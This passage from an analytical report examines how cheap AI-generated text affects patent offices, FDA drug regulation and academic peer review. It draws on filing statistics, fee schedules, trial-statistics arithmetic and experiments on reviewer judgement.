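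Ontario is going ahead with its own version, and its civil rules committee has drafted rules covering both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the text was due in November. If Ontario adopts the rules, American judges will be able to see how much time such hearings take before deciding whether to try again.

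## Patent offices: filings, fees and examination quality

Patent applications in the United States haven't surged as court filings have, even though software can write a patent application as easily as a court complaint and a patent office has to examine every application whose owner pays for it. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) received 475,233 new applications in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, 2% more than the year before, its director told Congress in *Statement of John A. Squires* (2026). The European Patent Office's total rose 1.4% in 2025, according to IT Brief UK.

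The number of applications waiting for a first response from the USPTO grew from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025, according to AGA (2026), an association of government accountants. By April 2026 it had fallen to 776,995, and the USPTO (2026) announced that, for the first time in nearly a decade, it was responding to more applications than it received. Examiners had therefore been falling behind since well before ChatGPT, so AI probably had little to do with the backlog.

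Counts of "AI patents" can give a false impression of a flood of AI-written applications. They cover inventions that involve AI, whether or not AI helped write the application, and leave out AI-written applications for other inventions. According to IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), offices worldwide granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, 83% more than three years earlier. Even by this count, US grants were about 7% lower than in 2023.

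### A surge where filing is cheap

In Australia, only provisional applications have surged. A *provisional application* describes an invention and secures a filing date. Anyone can file one for A$100, the office doesn't examine it, and the applicant has 12 months to follow it with a complete application. Provisional filings rose 58%, from 4,343 in 2024 to 6,867 in 2025, according to IP Australia's *Provisional patents and early-stage innovation* (2026). The share of applicants without an attorney rose from 27% to 52%, and 63% had never applied for a patent before.

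Mark Summerfield, who writes the blog Patentology, counted 2,563 provisional patent applications from self-represented applicants in the first ten months of 2025, up from 993 a year earlier. Attorneys filed 2,416, almost the same as before. In *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025), Summerfield writes that he can think of no plausible cause except AI. IP Australia is more cautious and calls the pattern consistent with AI tools. The text of the applications is still secret, so AI use can only be inferred from the timing, but the inference is a good one because self-represented applicants hadn't outnumbered attorneys in any of the previous thirty years.

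The largest filer of 2025 was a company registered on 12 December. It filed 158 provisional applications before the end of the month, all naming the same human inventor, according to Patentology's *Patent Filing Trends in 2025 Show Impact of AI* (2026).

Complete applications, which examiners have to read, fell by 0.4%. More complete applications may follow as the provisionals reach their 12-month deadlines. Summerfield found in 2017 that over 90% of self-filed provisionals had led to nothing further. At that rate, the 1,570 additional provisionals would produce at most 157 complete applications, about 0.5% of Australia's annual total. If AI helped half of the additional provisionals continue, the figure would be 2.6%, which is still manageable.

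The US could have a similar surge that nobody outside the USPTO can see. The office also accepts provisional applications without examining or publishing them, and its total of 475,233 doesn't include them.

### Fees, attorneys and inventors

A large company pays the USPTO $2,000 to file an ordinary application and have it examined, and an attorney often charges around $10,000 to write it. If AI cut the attorney's bill by 80%, the total would fall from $12,000 to $4,000. The company would still need an invention worth $4,000 to protect, and it would have to pay again to answer the examiner's objections.

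Fees deter individuals less, because someone who qualifies for the largest discount and has a chatbot write the application could apply for $400. In Australia, self-represented people filed 50% more complete applications in the first ten months of 2025 than a year earlier, but the increase was only from 373 to 559, and the country receives about 30,000 applications a year. Companies and universities file most applications, so the total depends mainly on how many inventions they think are worth patenting.

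US law also requires a human inventor, meaning a person who formed a definite idea of the complete invention. The office's November 2025 guidance applies the same standard whether or not the inventor used AI. The office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. The guidance replaced a 2024 version that used the test for joint inventors to decide whether a person had contributed enough to be an inventor.

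Patent examiners normally accept the inventors named on an application, so the requirement that an inventor be human does little to limit filings. It matters more in court, where a competitor can challenge a patent by showing that no human conceived the invention. This risk should concern a drug company more than it concerns someone who files 158 provisional applications in three weeks.

Large companies could still flood patent offices with applications, because they can afford the fees and the attorneys. In Japan, SoftBank has reportedly filed about five times as many applications as the next-largest applicant, Canon, and AI is probably part of the reason.

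#### What AI-drafted applications are like

Patent offices usually keep applications secret for 18 months, and examination takes longer. In late 2025 Summerfield looked for published Australian applications from the past year that seemed AI-drafted and found none. It is therefore too early to compare length, number of claims and success rates. The USPTO won't finish examining most of its 2025 applications until 2027 or later.

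Opinions differ on how well AI drafts patent applications. Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said at a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted applications in blind tests, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. Summerfield expects newcomers to do badly with the same tools. An application has to explain how to make the invention work, and an applicant who leaves something out can't add it later without losing the original filing date. A newcomer may not know that anything is missing, but an experienced attorney would notice, so both views could be right.

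In August 2026 the USPTO reprimanded an attorney over a chart with citations to a patent's record that AI had invented. This was the office's first discipline order based on AI use (Nikolaidis 2026, *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order*).

### How the USPTO cut its backlog

In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the USPTO's backlog had fallen to about 756,000 applications by August (*Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality*). To reduce the backlog, the USPTO required examiners to review more applications, reduced their training and expanded the use of AI search tools. IPO's *USPTO Officials Highlight Backlog Reduction, AI Tools, and Anti-Fraud Efforts* (2026) reports that the agency was also hiring and had moved experienced examiners back to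 examining.

Squires had hoped to reach 688,000 by the end of September. The longer-term goal is to get below 599,000, which GAO thinks is unlikely before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in 2025 and was still 7.6% in August 2026. In an office with 8,500 examiners, that increase would mean about 650 departures a year instead of 250. Recruits take years to fully replace those who leave, because junior examiners get more hours for each application.

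Meanwhile, the average wait for a final decision rose by 11%, from 26.2 months in January 2025 to about 29 in August 2026. Some of the increase comes from examining the oldest applications first. An office that finishes ten three-year-old applications instead of ten one-year-old ones reports a longer average wait, though it has helped the people who had waited longest. But Squires had expected the average to stay below 28.1 months.

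#### Quality under a heavier workload

Examiners, their union and others GAO interviewed warned that heavier workloads and less training could lower the quality of examination and lead more examiners to leave. The union has its own reasons to oppose heavier workloads, and GAO didn't show that quality had already fallen. The warning is still credible, because examiners at the same office seem to have made more mistakes when promotion left them less time for each application.

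The USPTO says it cut the backlog while exceeding all its quality targets. It sets a separate target for each legal requirement, which can hide how many patents have at least one defect. In fiscal 2023, between 92% and 98% of patents met each of four requirements, but only 84% met all four, according to an earlier GAO review. Examiners also told GAO in 2025 that the office still rewarded speed and output over quality, according to IPWatchdog's *GAO Says USPTO Falls Short on Oversight, Patent Quality Efforts* (2025).

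#### Applicants who come back

After a final rejection, applicants can pay for another round of examination by filing a *request for continued examination*. These requests have "ballooned", partly because the US patent office has been getting through new applications faster, according to Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests*. More first responses from the office lead to more rejections, and some rejected applicants try again.

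The backlog figure includes only applications that no examiner has yet answered, so it leaves out those that come back for another round. If the backlog falls by 80,000 but 30,000 more applications come back, examiners' workload has fallen by much less than 80,000 applications.

### Charging for length

The USPTO raised its fees in January 2025 and added new ones for applications that take more work. Several depend on the number of *claims*, the numbered sentences that define what a patent covers. An *independent claim* stands on its own, while a dependent claim adds detail to another one. Large companies pay the following:

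| What the applicant files | Fee |
|---|---|
| Each claim beyond 20 | $200 |
| Each independent claim beyond 3 | $600 |
| Continuation more than 6 years after the original application | $2,700 |
| Continuation more than 9 years after it | $4,000 |
| More than 50, 100 or 200 references | $200, $500 or $800 in total |
| First request for continued examination | $1,500 |
| Each later request | $2,860 |

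An application with 40 claims, five of them independent, costs $5,200 more than one that stays within the limits. A language model can write the 20 extra claims in a minute, but the examiner has to consider every one. The extra fee discourages long applications without excluding anyone, since an applicant with 20 claims pays nothing extra. The funder in the earlier example instead required more pages as writing got easier.

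The charge for references is too low to discourage applicants from submitting large numbers of them. An examiner who spent five minutes on each of 250 references would need almost 21 hours, about as long as many examiners get for the whole application. Submitting that many costs the applicant $800, so most applicants will still send everything rather than risk being accused of withholding something.

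A *continuation* is a new application that relies on the description and date of an earlier one but makes different claims. Companies can use one to claim a product that a competitor has since started selling, if the original description covers it. AI makes it easier to look for such opportunities and draft the claims. The new charges apply only after six years, so they don't affect most early continuations.

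The office's trademark division has some evidence that fees can change what applicants submit. In January 2025 it introduced new forms and a fee rule that rewarded complete applications. Squires reports that the share of complete applications then rose from 66% to 83%, descriptions of goods and services got shorter, and the wait for a first response fell from 6.1 months to 4.5. The division also hired staff and added AI tools, so these changes can't be attributed to the fees alone.

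A patent office can't adjust its fees quickly when AI makes applications easier to write. Changing them generally takes about two years, according to a former USPTO director's evidence to Congress (*Written Testimony of David J. Kappos*, 2026). Work on the 2025 fees must therefore have begun around the time ChatGPT appeared, and the office didn't design them for AI. The USPTO also lets applicants file first and pay later, so fees don't stop some from filing large numbers of spurious applications and never paying. A new fraud unit deals with these, but processing them still wastes the office's resources.

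The office's guidance on sworn statements does invite applicants to submit more evidence that their invention is the kind of thing the law allows them to patent. Test results showing that a new method makes a computer run faster could settle an argument quickly, but a chatbot's ten-page opinion that the method is a technical improvement would only give the examiner more to read.

### Faster searches and shorter applications

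Since July 2025, USPTO examiners have had to use AI search tools on every application. Squires reports that examiners now cite foreign documents more often, which is an improvement if they used to miss them. Squires doesn't say how much time the tools save. The tools speed up the search, but an examiner still has to judge whether the documents found make the invention obvious.

The USPTO's ASAP! pilot ran an automated search before an examiner looked at the application and sent the applicant a list of up to ten documents. The applicant could then narrow the claims or withdraw. Applicants who learn that their invention is already patented may withdraw, which saves the examiner the whole review. The office wanted at least 3,200 applications, or about 0.7% of a year's filings. It moved the pilot's end date from April 2026 to June at the latest and announced that it was waiving the fee for joining,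 so it was probably short of volunteers. Volunteers may also be more willing than other applicants to fix their claims. A fair test would send the list to a random half of applicants and compare how long examiners spent on each group.

Another pilot, which began in October 2025, moves an application up the queue if it has only one independent claim and no more than ten claims in all. The applicant gets a faster answer in exchange for giving the examiner a shorter file. If everyone joined, no application would move ahead of the others, but examiners would have far fewer claims to read. That reduction disappears if applicants put the claims they removed into a continuation a year later.

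The office's acting patents commissioner, Barry Schindler, hopes to go further by giving examiners AI agents. He said these could shorten the process to one year because "you can pick up the phone and have conversations" (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). A ten-minute call with an applicant can settle what would otherwise take months of letters. Whether agents free enough time for those calls depends on how much of the agents' work examiners have to check.

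### Machine-generated prior art

AI can also add to examiners' work without anyone filing an application. A patent must cover something new, so a published description can block a later patent even if its author never built the thing described. In 2016 the artist Alexander Reben started a project called All Prior Art, which published computer-generated combinations of text from existing patents to keep the ideas free for everyone. Most made little sense, but a current language model could write a million coherent variations on a single device, such as a hinge.

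A description blocks a patent only if the public could find it and a skilled person could make the invention from it. US examiners can generally presume that a skilled person could make the invention from a publication, and the applicant must then prove otherwise. Rebutting a vague machine-written page could therefore cost an inventor several thousand dollars in attorney's fees.

Examiners first have to find the relevant page. Suppose a search tool ranks documents by similarity, and an examiner spends five minutes on each of the top 30. If 20 of them are machine-written variations without workable detail, the examiner loses 100 minutes and may never reach a useful document ranked 35th. Better ranking would help, but it would require a program to detect whether a description is workable, which is harder than measuring similarity.

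Some of this material is useful. If a machine-written page properly explains an obvious variation on a hinge, it can stop a company from patenting that variation and charging others to use it. The case is harder when the difficulty lies in making the thing. In 2023 Google DeepMind released predicted structures for 380,000 potentially stable crystals. If a chemist spends five years learning to make one of them, the prediction may count against a patent on the crystal itself, although the method of making it could still be patentable. The chemist's best reply is evidence that nobody could have made the crystal from the prediction alone, which an examiner then has to judge as well.

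## Drug regulation: cheap documents, costly trials

Software can propose a new drug molecule in seconds, but a company must test the drug in patients before selling it. The most expensive step is usually the *pivotal trial*, the controlled study that regulators rely on most when deciding whether to approve a drug. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) cites estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single pivotal trial, which may also take years.

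A company applies to the FDA twice. Before the first test in humans, it files an *investigational new drug application* (IND), which covers the animal studies, the manufacturing process, and the trial plan. After the human trials, it files a much larger application to sell the drug. AI can help with every part of both applications, but it can replace only some of the work.

| Part of the file | What software can produce | What someone still has to collect |
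|---|---|---|
| Candidate molecule | Thousands of designs | Samples of the molecule and laboratory tests |
| Animal safety | Predictions that may replace some studies | Results of the remaining studies |
| Dose | Simulations of how the body handles the drug | Blood samples from volunteers |
| Pivotal trial | The plan, the analysis code and the report | Patients, followed for months or years |
| Manufacturing | Models of the production process | Batches of the drug and tests on them |
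| Summaries and label | Drafts of nearly all the text | – |

AI can therefore produce more drug candidates and longer files, but the supply of money and patients still limits the number of trials. The FDA has responded by asking companies for more information about AI-produced analyses. It has also proposed asking most companies for fewer trials.

### Rules for AI-made analyses

The FDA's drug centre received one application with AI components in 2016 and has received more than 1,000 since, according to an official cited in Eglovitch (2025), *FDA officials*. In 2024, 248 investigational new drug applications (INDs) had AI components. Companies use AI to select patients, predict outcomes, model doses and monitor safety after approval. These counts don't show how many reports a language model wrote.

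In January 2025 the agency proposed a procedure for judging such analyses, in FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). One of its examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants an AI model to pick out low-risk participants who can go home. It would go through seven steps:

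1. State the question, which here is who can safely go home.
2. Define the model's *context of use*, meaning exactly what it does and whether other evidence contributes to the answer. In this example, the model alone decides, using participants' characteristics and laboratory results.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Both are high here, so the risk is high.
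4. Plan how to show that the model is credible. The plan describes the model, its training data and how the company will test it on data it has never seen.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, introduce safeguards, change the model or give up the idea.

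In another example, a camera system checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug. A wrong amount could harm patients, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch. That check reduces the model's influence, so the risk is only medium. A company can reduce what it has to prove about its software by also collecting ordinary evidence.

This is mainly a quality demand, because a company can't pass a test on independent data by writing more. It could still become a volume demand, because the FDA may ask for a high-risk model's architecture, parameters, training settings and the history of every dataset, and a language model can write many pages on each. The agency limits how much it has to read by asking for less about low-risk models. It may also let a company keep the final report on file for inspectors instead of submitting it.

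The procedure doesn't cover AI that discovers drugs, which is reasonable because a trial tests a molecule the same way regardless of who or what designed it. It also doesn't cover AI that drafts the application, the kind most likely to make files longer, unless the drafting affects patients' safety, the drug's quality or the reliability of study results.

None of this is binding. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed the document as a draft in mid-2026. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July the drug centre added guidance on checking AI software in manufacturing and clinical studies to its list of 85 planned documents. The commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have all left, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports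 doubts about who now directs the agency's AI work.

The European Medicines Agency's 2024 reflection paper on AI also matches scrutiny to risk, but it is firmer on two points. A model used in a pivotal trial may not keep learning from that trial's data, and results from AI drug discovery that a company submits as evidence must meet the same standards as other evidence. In January 2026 the two agencies published ten joint principles for using AI in drug development, which the FDA says companies "can consider".

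### One trial instead of two

For decades the FDA normally expected two successful pivotal trials. Since 1997 the law has also let it approve a drug on one trial plus *confirmatory evidence*, meaning other evidence that the drug works. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, then head of the agency's biologics centre, and Martin Makary, then its commissioner, announced that one trial would become the default.

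Prasad and Makary argue that requiring two trials made sense when scientists knew little about why drugs worked. Researchers can now often show that a drug reaches its target and changes the disease in the expected way. Both trials can also be bad, for example if they compare the drug with a treatment doctors no longer use. Prasad and Makary would rather reviewers spend their limited time making sure one trial is good than reading two. They reserve the right to ask for more when a drug's mechanism is vague, or when the trial measures a short-term or indirect outcome or has some other weakness.

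The announcement had critics inside and outside the agency. Richard Pazdur, who led its cancer centre for years, said he left partly because of the change and how the agency announced it. In Al-Faruque (2026), *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked whom the two men had consulted and what data they had used. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the listed considerations reasonable but wanted much more detail. He also noted that over half of approvals already rested on one trial plus supporting evidence, so the practical change may be smaller than the announcement suggests.

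Prasad and Makary have since left the FDA. Makary's acting successor told a member of Congress that journal articles by the two men were not agency guidance, according to The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2026). The articles named in the *News Roll* were about other policies, however. A lawyer who advises drug companies told PharmaVoice that many companies wait to see whether such an article is real policy.

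The FDA kept the idea of relying on a single trial plus confirmatory evidence, and set it out more formally in a revised draft guidance in June 2026, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft is open to comment and not yet in force. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the single trial would have to be persuasive enough to provide most of the evidence of effectiveness. It should include a broad range of patients at several sites, compare the drug with current care and lose track of few participants. The trial would also have to be stronger when the confirmatory evidence is weaker.

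### Why the number of candidates matters

Regulators usually accept at most a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass a trial by luck (a one-sided error rate of 0.025). If companies test 1,000 ineffective drugs, about 25 will pass one trial. If each drug has to pass a second, independent trial, the chance of passing both falls to 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.000625, so on average fewer than one of the 1,000 will pass. Prasad and Makary give these rates as 250 and 6 in 10,000.

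How much this matters depends on what companies bring to trial. Suppose each trial detects an effective drug 90% of the time.

| Drugs tested | Effective | Effective drugs passing one trial | Ineffective drugs passing one trial | Ineffective share of those passing one | Ineffective share of those passing two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 45 | about 1 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 450 | about 13 | 3% | under 0.1% |
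| 1,000 | 50 | 45 | about 24 | 35% | 1.4% |

If AI gives companies ten times as many candidates of the same quality, ten times as many ineffective drugs are approved, but doctors can trust an approved drug as much as before. If none of the added candidates work, more than a third of the drugs that pass one trial are ineffective. To bring that share back to 3% with one trial, the regulator would have to lower the allowed false-positive rate from 0.025 to about 0.0013, and companies would need larger trials to keep detecting the drugs that work.

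The June draft allows for this. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA warns that a significance threshold of 0.025 may not be strict enough when a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial. It might also accept a weaker result when earlier knowledge makes success likely. Nobody yet knows which case will be typical of AI-designed drugs. Prasad and Makary think drug discovery is becoming more precise, which would make the average candidate better. But better discovery tools also make it easier to find an argument for testing a poor candidate.

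The cost of trials should prevent the worst case in the table, since testing 950 useless drugs at $30 million each would cost $28.5 billion. Tetenov's rule compares a trial's cost with the expected profit from passing by luck. It also shows how much deterrence the second trial provided. With one $30 million trial and a 2.5% chance of passing, a company with a useless drug can expect to profit only if approval is worth more than $1.2 billion. If the company needs two successes, and pays for the second trial only after the first succeeds, approval has to be worth about $49 billion.

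No ordinary drug earns $49 billion in profit, but a bestseller can earn more than $1.2 billion. Under a one-trial rule, a company that privately doubts its drug may therefore find it worthwhile to run the trial anyway, especially if the trial is cheap. If the trial cost $150 million, the company would need to expect $6 billion in profit. Requiring confirmatory evidence deters such companies further only if that evidence is hard to produce for a drug that doesn't work.

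### A stricter threshold or a second trial

A regulator can get the same protection against chance findings from one trial as from two by setting the error rate at 0.000625, which requires the result to exceed 3.23 standard errors instead of 1.96. With the same total number of patients, one trial is also slightly better at detecting effective drugs. If each of two 500-patient trials has a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug, the drug passes both 81% of the time. A single trial of 1,000 patients at the stricter threshold has the same false positive rate and detects the drug 91% of the time. About 800 patients would be enough to match the 81%.

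Califf told Al-Faruque that many of the large heart trials he had worked on essentially met the statistical standard of two trials. The new default doesn't require a single trial to meet that standard, so a company could run one trial of 500 patients at the usual significance level of 0.025 and use other evidence in place of the second trial.

A stricter threshold protects against chance results but does little about a flaw in the trial. Patients may guess from a side effect that they are taking the real drug and report feeling better, or a clinic may record outcomes carelessly. Suppose such a flaw makes a useless drug look better by three standard errors in a trial of 500 patients. The drug then passes the usual threshold 85% of the time. Doubling the number of patients reduces the random error but not the effect of the flaw, so the drug also passes the stricter threshold about 85% of the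 time.

The useless drug would pass a second 500-patient trial without the flaw only 2.5% of the time, and would pass both trials about 2% of the time. But if the same company repeats the flawed design, the drug would pass both 72% of the time. A second trial is therefore much more valuable when different investigators run it at different hospitals than when it copies the first.

This supports part of Prasad and Makary's argument, because two trials with a shared flaw give false assurance. Their alternative depends on reviewers finding the flaw by examining a single trial more closely. Reviewers may well notice an outdated comparison treatment, which is visible in the trial plan, but they are less likely to notice that a clinic recorded its data badly.

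### Could software generate the confirmatory evidence?

Some substitutes for a second trial are much harder to produce than others. Prasad and Makary list research on the drug's mechanism, results in a related disease, animal studies, information about similar drugs, and *real-world evidence*, which comes from sources such as medical records. Trials of a similar approved drug count as collected evidence, even though another company collected it. So does an experiment showing that the drug reached its target in patients' tissue.

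A language model trained on the literature can write a plausible account of how almost any molecule ought to work as a drug, and it can revise the account after the trial to fit the results. If reviewers accepted such accounts for 90% of useless drugs that had passed one trial, the requirement would reduce false successes only from 25 per 1,000 to about 22. A second trial would reduce them to fewer than one.

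Real-world evidence falls between documents and trials. It comes from records of real patients, but those records already exist and software can analyse them in many ways. If a company tries 20 analyses, each with a 2.5% chance of favouring a useless drug, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will favour it. The true figure would be lower, because analyses of the same records tend to agree. At 40%, about ten useless drugs per 1,000 would pass the trial and also have supporting evidence.

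The FDA's June draft sets a high standard on paper. According to Arnold & Porter, confirmatory evidence must be strong and reliable enough to provide the support that a second trial would have given. The agency also wants companies to present their planned evidence early, and no later than the start of the pivotal trial. Like preregistration at a journal, this keeps a company from picking the best of 20 analyses afterwards, and it is probably the best protection in the draft.

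Reviewers could also rerun the analysis if they had the underlying records. They routinely do this with trial data, but hospitals and data companies are often reluctant to hand over individual patients' records. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on addressing patient-level data challenges for RWD/RWE* reports that the FDA is looking for ways to help companies submit them.

Even when data are reported honestly, a persuasive story about a drug's mechanism could lower the standard of evidence twice. It could serve as confirmatory evidence, and it could also convince reviewers that the drug was likely to work, which might justify a weaker threshold for the trial. The FDA could avoid this by requiring different evidence for each purpose.

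Europe has long let companies rely on one pivotal trial, but on stricter terms. Under 2001 guidance, regulators expect a single trial to be exceptionally convincing, usually with a p-value well below the ordinary 0.05. The lower p-value protects against chance findings about as well as a second trial would, but it doesn't protect against a flawed design. However, European regulators have traditionally relied more than the FDA on companies' own analyses of trial data, and have only recently been testing whether to request patient-level data.

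Pitts wonders whether regulators in Europe, Japan and elsewhere will follow the FDA. If they don't, companies that want to sell worldwide may run the second trial anyway. The savings from the new default would then go mostly to companies that sell only in America or want to start selling there while the second trial continues.

### Fewer reviewers

Prasad and Makary expect "a surge in drug development" from the new default. The FDA would have to handle it with fewer people. In the year to September 2025, the drug centre had a net loss of 1,093 employees and the biologics centre a net loss of 224, according to RAPS. Both had grown the year before. The FDA Group reports that hiring at the drug centre exceeded departures by 26 people in spring 2026, while the biologics centre lost another six.

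The FDA still had over 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It also has no permanent leader. On 1 December, Gardner (2026) reported another temporary appointment in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*.

The FDA's staff losses have had a noticeable but not drastic effect on drug decisions. An investment bank's analysis found that the agency completed 78% of approvals on time in the second half of 2025, compared with 85–90% in the past, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. The number of approvals seemed to be holding up in 2026. But many of those who left had decades of experience, and companies told advisers that less experienced staff were asking them odd questions.

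Overwork could also push decisions towards rejection. Elizabeth Jungman, a lawyer who used to work at the FDA, told PharmaVoice that a reviewer near a deadline can gain time by sending the company a letter declining approval for now. In her experience, rejecting is sometimes easier than approving. Rushed patent examiners err towards approval instead, but at the FDA the company has to prove its case. An unnecessary rejection keeps a good drug from patients, and the company's reply gives reviewers more to read.

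### Elsa

The FDA hopes to make up some of the lost time with Elsa, a language model it introduced for all staff in June 2025. Reviewers can use Elsa to summarise documents, search the literature and draft reports. The agency is connecting the latest version to a new platform that combines more than 40 of its data sources, so staff won't have to upload each file. Turow's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* quotes officials as estimating that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information for a review. If Elsa halved that time and its output needed no checking, each reviewer could handle about a third more files.

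Little is known about how accurate Elsa is at this work. At the 2026 meeting, officials reported 98% accuracy for AI that removes confidential passages from documents before the agency releases them. That figure can't be applied to drug reviews, because recognising a trade secret is a different task from noticing that a trial lost track of the patients who did worst. According to Eglovitch, one official in the generic drugs office called Elsa "fantastic for users", which is evidence that people like it but doesn't show that its summaries are right.

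Steven Musser, an official who oversees food research, said the agency's AI tools might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three didn't, without accounting for the quality of the studies. The tools can also give different answers to the same question. Counting papers is especially risky when they are easy to produce, because an applicant could shift the balance by adding weak ones. Reviewers who use Elsa to find studies and then read the important ones themselves avoid most of this problem, but they save less time.

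The FDA has built a system for testing language models' output against its own data. Results for drug applications would be much more informative than the redaction figure, especially if they showed how often Elsa omitted a safety problem that reviewers had found. Turow advises companies to run their applications through AI before filing, to find what the agency's tools are likely to flag. Companies could then correct real mistakes before a reviewer sees them, but they could also learn to word a weakness so that the software misses it.

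### Outside help with first human trials

The FDA is also trying to reduce the work in INDs, the applications for first human trials. According to its *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), companies "routinely over-submit data" because they don't know what the agency needs at this stage and fear that it will put their trial on hold. Wagner described the same incentive in environmental regulation, and AI makes the extra material easier to write.

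The FDA's first remedy is to tell companies more clearly what a first trial requires. This needs no new fee or technology, and it should reduce the companies' work and the reviewers' reading. It won't help much if companies still think a longer file is safer, so reviewers would have to show in practice that they don't punish short ones.

The second remedy is a pilot programme in which outside institutions, such as university hospitals and research companies, would help prepare these applications by giving advice and doing a preliminary review. Wicks (2026), in *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, explains that the pilot mainly aims to change what happens before the FDA's 30-day review begins, not to shorten the review itself. The agency planned to choose the institutions by the end of 2026 and accept the first applications in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited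 IND pilot* (2026).

Competition motivates the pilot more than overload does, because early trials that may take up to two years in the United States take nine months in China. But the pilot would also add reviewers, which the agency lacks. Eglovitch reports that drug companies want to know exactly what role the institutions will have (*Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA’s expedited IND pilot*, 2026). The National Center for Health Research opposes the plan in its current form, though it sees benefits in collaboration (*Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program*, 2026). The MRCT Center, a research group on clinical trials, supports the goal but warns of added cost, complexity and conflicts of interest (*Public Comments submitted to FDA*, 2026).

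The conflict of interest would be most serious if companies chose and paid the institution. An institution that found many problems would lose clients to a more lenient one. To guard against this, the FDA could recheck a random tenth of the applications in full and publish how often each institution had missed something important. Repeating every preliminary review would also guard against it, but would save the FDA no time.

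## Experiments with reviewers and AI review tools

In the funder's example, longer applications stopped causing overload once the cost of checking had fallen as much as the cost of writing. Machine reading is already very cheap. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that AAAI, a large AI conference, produced an AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 a paper. It is harder to establish whether such a review can replace an expert's reading, and the answer depends partly on how well experts read.

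### What polish and length do to human judgement

In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) measured how much good writing helps a paper, using 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand. Two professional editors spent about six hours on each paper, making it easier to read without changing its content. Thirty economists then each judged five papers in the original version and five others in the edited version. None knew that some of the papers had been edited.

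The economists rated edited papers 0.2 standard deviations higher than unedited ones, and put their chance of accepting them for a conference at 67% rather than 59%. That chance rose by 11 percentage points for papers that were badly written to begin with and by 6 for the rest, but the sample is too small to establish that difference. *Certification under Cheap Generation* points out that better writing can make a paper's contribution easier to see, so the higher ratings don't prove that the economists made a mistake. The result applies best to triage, because the economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, closer to an editor's first look than to a full review.

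Experts also give longer reviews higher ratings. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten referee reports from the 2022 NeurIPS conference and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755. They repeated summaries and pasted in the paper's abstract, but added nothing new. They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers to rate the short or the long version of one report. The long versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. The biggest increase on any single criterion was for coverage, although both versions covered the same points.

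Those were reports about papers, so we have to extrapolate somewhat to apply the result to submissions. If reviewers react to long applications in the same way, asking for more material rewards padding as well as giving reviewers more to read. Researchers could measure how length affects accuracy by planting the same error in two versions of a paper, one with 50 pages of appendices and one without, and counting how many referees find it in each.

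Human reviewers might find very few flaws in any case. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. GPT-4 could identify some of the flaws. An AI tool could improve on the human reviewers' rate without being very accurate.

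### AI feedback to reviewers

Software can comment on a referee's report instead of on the paper. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested this on a randomly selected half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these reviews, a chain of five language model calls produced suggestions for improving it, at a cost of about 50 cents. Two calls drafted feedback, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed anything inaccurate or petty, and the last formatted the result. The tool looked for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper, and rude remarks. It didn't add its own criticisms of the paper, and reviewers could ignore its suggestions.

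Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reports, compared with 9% of the control group. Two researchers compared 100 revised reports with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the 100 revised reports came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, and revised reports were on average 80 words longer. Part of the preference may come from the length effect that Goldberg and colleagues found.

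The feedback probably made reviews more useful to authors, but it also gave everyone more to read. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the tool had been active, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

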